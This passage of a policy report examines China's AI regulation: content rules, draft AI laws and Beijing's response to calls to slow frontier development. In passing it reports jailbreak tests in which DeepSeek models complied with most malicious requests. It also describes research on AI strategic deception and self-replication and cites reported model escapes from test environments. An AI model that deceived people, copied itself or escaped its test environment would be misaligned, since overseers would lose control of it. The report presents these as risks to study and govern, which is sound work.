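Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the first industry commitments in December 2024. China Media Project found that ten of them also helped write the content standard. According to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a revised version of the commitments in July 2025 added the prevention of frontier risks, and CAICT, a state-linked institute, promised to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. These promises are less specific than a published policy stating which abilities would make a company stop. The American evaluation group METR listed twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None was Chinese, though some Chinese developers may have published one since.

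The leadership plans to strengthen the approval system. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, along with risk monitoring and emergency response. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

### Have the content rules made Chinese models safer?

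The rules have changed what the models say about politics. In July 2025 China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also recommended official initiatives. DeepSeek's answer came through a foreign service, which suggests that the company trained political caution into the model rather than relying only on filters in its Chinese app.

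The same DeepSeek model had much weaker safeguards against other kinds of harm. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The American government wants customers to choose American AI, which may have biased the comparison, but the gap is too large for bias alone to explain.

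An earlier test suggests that the content rules are not the cause of the weakness. In January 2025 the American company Cisco used an automated jailbreak to put 50 harmful prompts to DeepSeek's original R1, and it blocked none of them. Meta's Llama 3.1, which never had to pass a Chinese test, failed to block 96 per cent, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26 per cent. Developers' efforts to resist attacks seem to have mattered more than their countries' rules. All these models are old, and newer Chinese ones may do better.

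None of these results measures the models' ability to cause mass harm, though some Chinese researchers do study it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. One new experiment examines whether an agent can copy itself when computing resources are scarce, and another follows agents that expand their own memory and tools. The researchers also test ways to reduce these risks. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China still lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and CAICT wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that safety testing was becoming harder. The laboratory's work is still a better starting point than the question banks, and the CAC could ask the laboratory to run such tests on the strongest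 models awaiting approval.

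## Would a national AI law create licences for the most capable models?

China has no national AI law, and the government has not published a draft. Legal scholars have written several drafts since 2023. One draft would require companies to get a licence for listed AI activities, which could include training a frontier model. The others rely mainly on supervision and risk grading.

### Three years of plans

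| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The State Council announced that it would work towards a draft AI law |
| 2024 | The State Council planned to submit a draft to the national legislature that year |
| 2025 | The State Council dropped the draft law from its annual plan |
| May 2026 | The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but listed no draft law |
| 3 November 2026 | The planning agency, the NDRC, said work on a comprehensive law would speed up |

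DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* recounts that the 2023 announcement came a few months after ChatGPT became famous. The 2024 plan was the firmest so far, but the draft it mentioned was never public, according to Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024).

The State Council's 2026 plan commits to less on AI than its preface suggests. The preface contains the promise about AI, but none of the 14 draft laws listed for submission or the 28 in preparation is on AI, according to the full translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Under the legislature's own 2026 plan, those responsible are to research and draft AI legislation, with its timing left to circumstances, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026).

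In November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised faster work on a "foundational" and comprehensive law, along with separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that the justice minister had promised faster research on AI legislation in March. Officials promised faster work three times in one year without giving a date for the law or publishing a text.

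### What the Cybersecurity Law now covers

One national law does now address AI. A new Article 20 in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the state to support AI innovation, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article contains no detailed duties for companies but gives regulators a statutory basis for later AI rules.

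The article places duties on the state. It does not define a frontier model, name a regulator, require anyone to report a training run or authorise anyone to stop one. When Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature's standing committee, summarised the amendment in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026), he mentioned accountability, data security and personal information but not AI.

Trial measures on ethics review, in force since March 2026, reach further into research. Organisations must set up internal ethics committees, and some high-risk work, including highly autonomous AI for safety-critical uses, may also need review by outside experts. This could catch a dangerous project early. But the first reviewers work for the organisation whose project they judge, and a general-purpose model may have no safety-critical use until after training.

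### The Model AI Law

A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024. Its drafters, who included government advisers, came from one company and 20 academies and universities, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

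*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) would create a "negative list", a tool China already uses for foreign investment. A company would need a licence for any AI activity on the list and would only have to register the rest. Akin explains that the drafters chose this split to spare most of the industry heavy compliance costs. The draft also proposes a dedicated AI regulator and special duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

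A frontier developer would therefore need permission to train a model only if the list included frontier training. The draft places duties on developers as well as on companies that offer services, so a licence could be required before a product launches. But officials could instead list only sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, and let developers train models without a licence.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) keeps the negative list. It adds protection for whistleblowers, which could encourage engineers to report a forbidden training run, and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI.

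### Zhang Linghan's draft

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, and six other scholars published a rival draft in March 2024. Their *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on promoting the industry. Article 17 would have the state support research on foundation models and general-purpose AI, and Article 24 would in many cases let developers train on copyrighted material without paying.

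These are the articles that come closest to control over training:

- Article 2 applies the law to development inside mainland China, and to development elsewhere if it may affect China's national security or public interest.
- Article 9 requires developers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits.
- Article 16 lets officials put another operator in charge of a computing centre if serious risks arise in running it.
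- Article 33 requires providers to tell users about any licence or public filing that a product has.

Article 2 would cover a developer's training run in Malaysia, although officials would still have to find the run and reach the people behind it. Article 16 is the most interesting because it gives officials a power over computers themselves. Its stated purpose is to keep the centre running, so an official would have to stretch it to halt a training run.

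The draft also puts "critical AI" under special supervision, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Legal 500 describes this as tighter governance of advanced systems and mentions a licensing mechanism only for the Model Law. Under Zhang's draft, a frontier developer would probably face closer inspection than an ordinary company, but would not need permission to begin.

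### The Zhejiang University draft

Zhejiang University released the newest proposal on 24 September 2026, and it drew wider press attention in October. The drafters visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, as well as leading internet firms, and cut their text from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, the law professor behind the proposal's central idea, told Red Star News that the danger comes from a mismatch between a system and its task, not from how powerful the system is (*浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, 2026).

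The draft sets four levels for a system's ability to act, from assisting a person to working autonomously. It sets another four for the system's "cognitive maturity", which includes accuracy, security and how easily a human can take over. It grades the impact of the task on three levels, and presumes a high impact for anything that affects life, liberty or public safety. Sun gives the example of a medical system that reads scans quickly but reasons poorly about rare diseases, and would move it to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

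That remedy works for a weak diagnostic tool. It would do little about a model that can break into power networks, because the model would still have that ability after its owner assigned it to answer customers' emails, and a thief who copied it could use it for anything. A frontier model in training also has no particular task to grade.

Two other parts of the draft could apply to training. It bans developing prohibited applications, whatever their impact, and Sun wants graded entry requirements to apply throughout a system's life, including during research and testing. A model that became more capable could move into a stricter grade. But Sun concedes that the drafters still have to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. A developer could dispute both points, and the training run could finish before the dispute was settled.

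The university published version 2.0 on 7 November. According to *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026), the new material covers AI agents that act for a user. For instance, a customer could stop an agent before it paid for a meal, and the companies involved would have to halt any further steps they control. Officials would get no similar power to stop a developer's training run.

### One training run under the three drafts

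Suppose the Hangzhou start-up behind the hypothetical chatbot Lantern plans a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the draft export controls.

| | Model AI Law | Zhang's draft | Zhejiang draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A licence if the list covers such runs; otherwise registration at most | Risk assessment and human supervision; more if the model is "critical AI" | Assessment under the grading system |
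| Who decides | A new AI regulator | Government departments responsible for AI | Unclear |
| Could officials refuse? | Yes, if a licence is required | No general licence to refuse | Yes, for a banned application; otherwise unclear |
| Could they stop it halfway? | Probably, by withdrawing the licence | Only with some further power | Perhaps, after a new assessment |

China's general law on administrative licensing, in force since 2004, supports the "probably" in the first column. It lets an authority withdraw a valid licence when circumstances have changed greatly and the public interest requires it, but the authority must compensate the company for its losses. A licensed developer might therefore have a better claim to compensation than the tutoring companies did.

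### Why scholars disagree

Most Chinese scholars who write about AI legislation want a law. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a symposium with drafters from both the Model Law and Zhang's group, calls support for a law the mainstream view but notes serious disputes about the law's aims and specific rules.

Supporters of a national AI law complain that the present rules overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, blames the lack of a common purpose across separate laws and wants one dedicated statute. The present rules' low legal rank is also a problem. A lawyer interviewed in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) explains that courts can consult the Interim Measures on generative AI when judging whether a company took enough care, but cannot use them as a direct basis for deciding copyright infringement.

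Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same academy that led the Model Law, is among those who would rather wait. Zhi told Legal Daily that AI is too varied for one law, which might end up as a set of empty principles. Zhi wants legislators to pass a general law only once they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how China took a step-by-step approach to self-driving cars, with local trials leading to national standards.

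The other worry is that a law could slow growth. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, support a law with clear minimum safety requirements but warn that treating everything as a security matter would hurt innovation. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft responds to similar concerns from companies, which objected to duplicate paperwork and too many procedures before launch.

The objection about growth is strong against a licence for thousands of chatbots but much weaker against one for the dozen or so companies that can train a frontier model. A more serious problem is that a rule such as a computing threshold can become outdated within a year or two. Under the Model Law, the list would be revised without changing the statute. That works only if the regulator notices in time. Experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily worried about this because a technology's risks are hard to see early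 on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to control.

### What a statute would add

The Party can already order a company to stop without an AI law, and passing one would not take away that power. Zhao's report describes the legislature as working under the Party's "centralized, unified leadership". A law would mainly help the officials who have to carry out such an order.

A national AI law could create a licence that regulators could refuse to grant. Under the licensing law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through its own rules, which may help explain why the CAC's approval of chatbots is formally only a registration. A statute could also settle which agency is in charge and let its inspectors enter data centres and demand computing records long before anyone wanted to halt a training run.

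A national law would also change the penalties. State Council guidance from 2021 generally caps the fines that ministries can create in their own rules at 100,000 yuan, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The CAC could fine Didi far more because it was enforcing a national law. An AI law could set fines on a similar scale for unlicensed training.

Beijing might be able to get much of this without waiting for the legislature. The State Council can create licences by regulation where no law covers the matter, and its 2026 plan promises legislation on computing power. A regulation that made data centres report very large training runs would be more useful for a restraint order than a general AI law that left out training. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reports that Zhi, who opposes a hurried general law, still wants to move algorithm registration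 and safety assessments into higher-ranking legislation to make them easier to enforce. But if legislators merely copied the present system into a statute, companies could still train models without permission.

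## Does Beijing want to slow AI development?

The Chinese leadership does not want to slow AI development at present. In its plans it asks for more computing power, wider use and stronger models. Xi Jinping and other senior officials have warned that AI could escape human control, but none appears to have proposed a limit on training. The leadership might change its mind if Washington agreed to slow down too, or after a serious accident.

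### The plans for growth

In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The council set targets for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, mentions AI 30 times, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The government wants China to make its own advanced chips and basic software, and then use AI to raise productivity across the economy. The plan also includes the cautious phrase "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people. The Chinese term can mean general-purpose AI, so the phrase may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. At the meetings where the plan was released, the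 head of the planning agency, the NDRC, projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

Most of this is about using AI rather than building the strongest possible model. A factory can install today's models even if nobody trains a bigger one next year, so a limit on the very largest training runs would conflict with the plans less than a general halt would. Still, officials presumably expect better models to produce much of the later growth.

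The state also funds AI. The national AI fund that now owns a small stake in DeepSeek started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and cities add subsidies such as Shanghai's compute vouchers. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes how local governments have rushed to announce that they are using AI in places from hospital wards to factory floors since DeepSeek's success. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He was worried about waste rather than danger, but a governor who has just attracted an AI company would dislike a halt for either reason.

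Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the same reporters that the Party depends on growth for its legitimacy and doesn't want AI rules to scare away investment. This is also why the Party eased pressure on private business after 2022.

### The warnings about control

In late January 2026 Xi told officials from across the country that AI was as transformative as the steam engine and electricity. He also warned that China must not let it "spiral out of control" and told them to act early to prevent problems. He had made similar points to the Politburo in April 2025, and the Five-Year Plan's passage on monitoring risks and preparing for emergencies closely follows that wording.

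The new Five-Year Plan includes more on AI safety than the previous one, which had only a short phrase about safety technology. Because of that phrase, the new plan is not the first to mention AI safety, though some accounts describe it that way. Premier Li Qiang's annual work report in March 2026 mentioned AI governance for the first time, but also called for faster adoption of AI agents.

Other officials were more specific that month. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, stressed that AI must "remain under the control of people". Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wanted several departments to set up an emergency system for AI and hold regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin and is a delegate to the state's political advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape control. He also proposed using more AI in cyber defence, which his company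 sells.

These statements differ a good deal in authority:

| Statement | Who is behind it | Its practical weight |
|---|---|---|
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | The Party leadership and the national legislature | Ministries and provinces plan and budget around it |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | State Council | Ministries and provinces must carry it out; it puts no direct duty on companies |
| Xi's warning, January 2026 | Xi | No legal force, but officials study it and adjust their priorities |
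| Work report, March 2026 | The premier | Sets the government's priorities for the year |
| Li Lecheng's remarks, March 2026 | One minister | A sign of the ministry's priorities |
| Proposals by Miao and Qi, March 2026 | Individuals | Advice |
| Foreign ministry answers, autumn 2026 | The ministry's spokespeople | China's position towards other countries; no power over developers |

Xi's words matter most because agencies would cite them to justify a restraint order if the leadership wanted one. But agencies could also cite the same speech to justify developing AI faster.

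### How China answered the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

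Guo was milder when asked about the calls again on 15 September. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo said it was important to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI did not get out of control. Guo added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main forum.

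State media were harsher. On 16 September, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Two days later, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accused the American companies of protecting their market dominance and pointed out that they were still adding computing power and preparing new models. The Global Times often goes further than Chinese diplomats, so its articles are weak evidence of what the leadership has decided.

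The suspicion has some basis, however. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and to restrict its use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). An American's call for everyone to slow down is unlikely to persuade many people in Beijing when it comes with those requests.

But suspicion of American motives can't fully explain China's position. In a speech eight months before Amodei's essay, Xi warned Chinese officials about losing control of AI. An official can believe both that the danger is real and that American companies are using it to stay ahead.

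Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a different reason for not slowing down. 快科技, a Chinese technology site, reported on 8 October that Xu said people in China probably feel the risks less than Americans do because Chinese models are weaker. Xu added that Chinese developers should catch up first, and would then come to share the American companies' view. Xu has a commercial interest in this position, because Huawei sells the chips those developers would need to catch up. But if Xu is right, Chinese companies may become less opposed to a slower pace as their models improve.

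Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Altman disclosed that OpenAI had also slowed down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that senior Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December rejected the idea of slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought the pace should depend on evidence and the market, and recommended treating AI like civil aviation.

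Both experts were more open to restraint than the headlines suggest. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. The panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps build its successors, and some of those systems might fall under Gao's exception. Aviation regulation also allows restraint, since regulators can ground an aircraft and must certify a new type before it carries passengers. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. This warning supports checking a model during training, although Xue is not reported to have proposed that.

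### What the talks with Washington have produced

China and the United States have agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed on any limits to what companies may train.

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, in New York in September. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

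In early October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed what the November round of US-China AI talks could settle. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. The Yuyuan Tantian account is linked to state television and had spoken to someone on the Chinese negotiating side, so the list probably reflects official thinking.

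On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, there was no sign that the November round had taken place.

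Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and coordinate against its security risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, so the two governments may understand it differently.

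### Would Beijing slow down if Washington did?

China's public position best fits a willingness to hold back only if the United States does too. Guo said no country could solve the problem alone, and Xi asked for coordination, but neither promised that China would slow down if the United States did.

Washington has not taken up Beijing's offer to coordinate, and as long as it refuses, Beijing can keep calling for coordination without giving anything up. The Trump administration rejected the companies' calls for a slowdown in September, according to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

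A joint pause could suit the country that is behind. If American developers were eight months ahead and China alone paused for six months, the gap would grow to fourteen months. If both paused, it would stay at eight, and Chinese chipmakers would have six more months to improve their products. Each country would still need assurance that the other's companies had stopped.

### How American restrictions change the calculation

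Washington already barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but some of them trained models on chips they rented abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba warned three days later that the new rules could affect its plans for data centres outside China. Alibaba's quarterly capital spending had just risen 60 per cent from a year earlier, to 50.5 billion yuan. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) expect the rules to slow the development of Chinese models, in *Jensen Huang is back*.

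American developers are also making it harder for Chinese companies to use their models. Chinese companies have long relied on American models to improve their own, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, Chinese developers now face pressure from both the American government and their American rivals.

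These restrictions make it harder for Beijing to justify slowing down alone, because Chinese companies would lose time on top of the delays Washington has already caused. They also strengthen the position of people in Beijing who think American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. But a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from an agreement that slows the leading country.

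Beijing would probably ask for access to chips in return for restraint. But US trade representative Jamieson Greer said in September that chip export controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to Caixin. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) notes that the chip shortage gives Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip industry, so Washington may also have less to offer in future. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can still buy with a licence.

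### Would an accident change its mind?

Beijing has slowed technologies on its own after people died. In March 2025 a crash killed three university students who were using a Xiaomi car's assisted-driving mode. Carmakers had expected approval that year for more advanced self-driving systems and were preparing to mass-produce cars that used them, but The Star reports that regulators slowed the approvals.

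Nuclear power is a stronger example. Five days after the Fukushima disaster began in Japan in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants, and it did not resume them until October 2012. It did this even though China badly wanted the electricity, and without requiring other countries to stop first.

In both cases, regulators already had the power to withhold permission, and everyone could see what had gone wrong. They also let existing cars and most reactors under construction continue. After an AI accident, they would probably start by blocking what they already can, such as the launch of new services, and might leave training alone.

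Beijing's response would also depend heavily on the kind of accident. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese city's power supply, the Politburo would hear of it within hours. It might never hear of a model that escaped from its test environment and hurt nobody, especially if the developer kept quiet. China's cybersecurity standards committee listed reported escapes of this kind in its September 2026 safety framework, but Beijing has not yet limited training in response.
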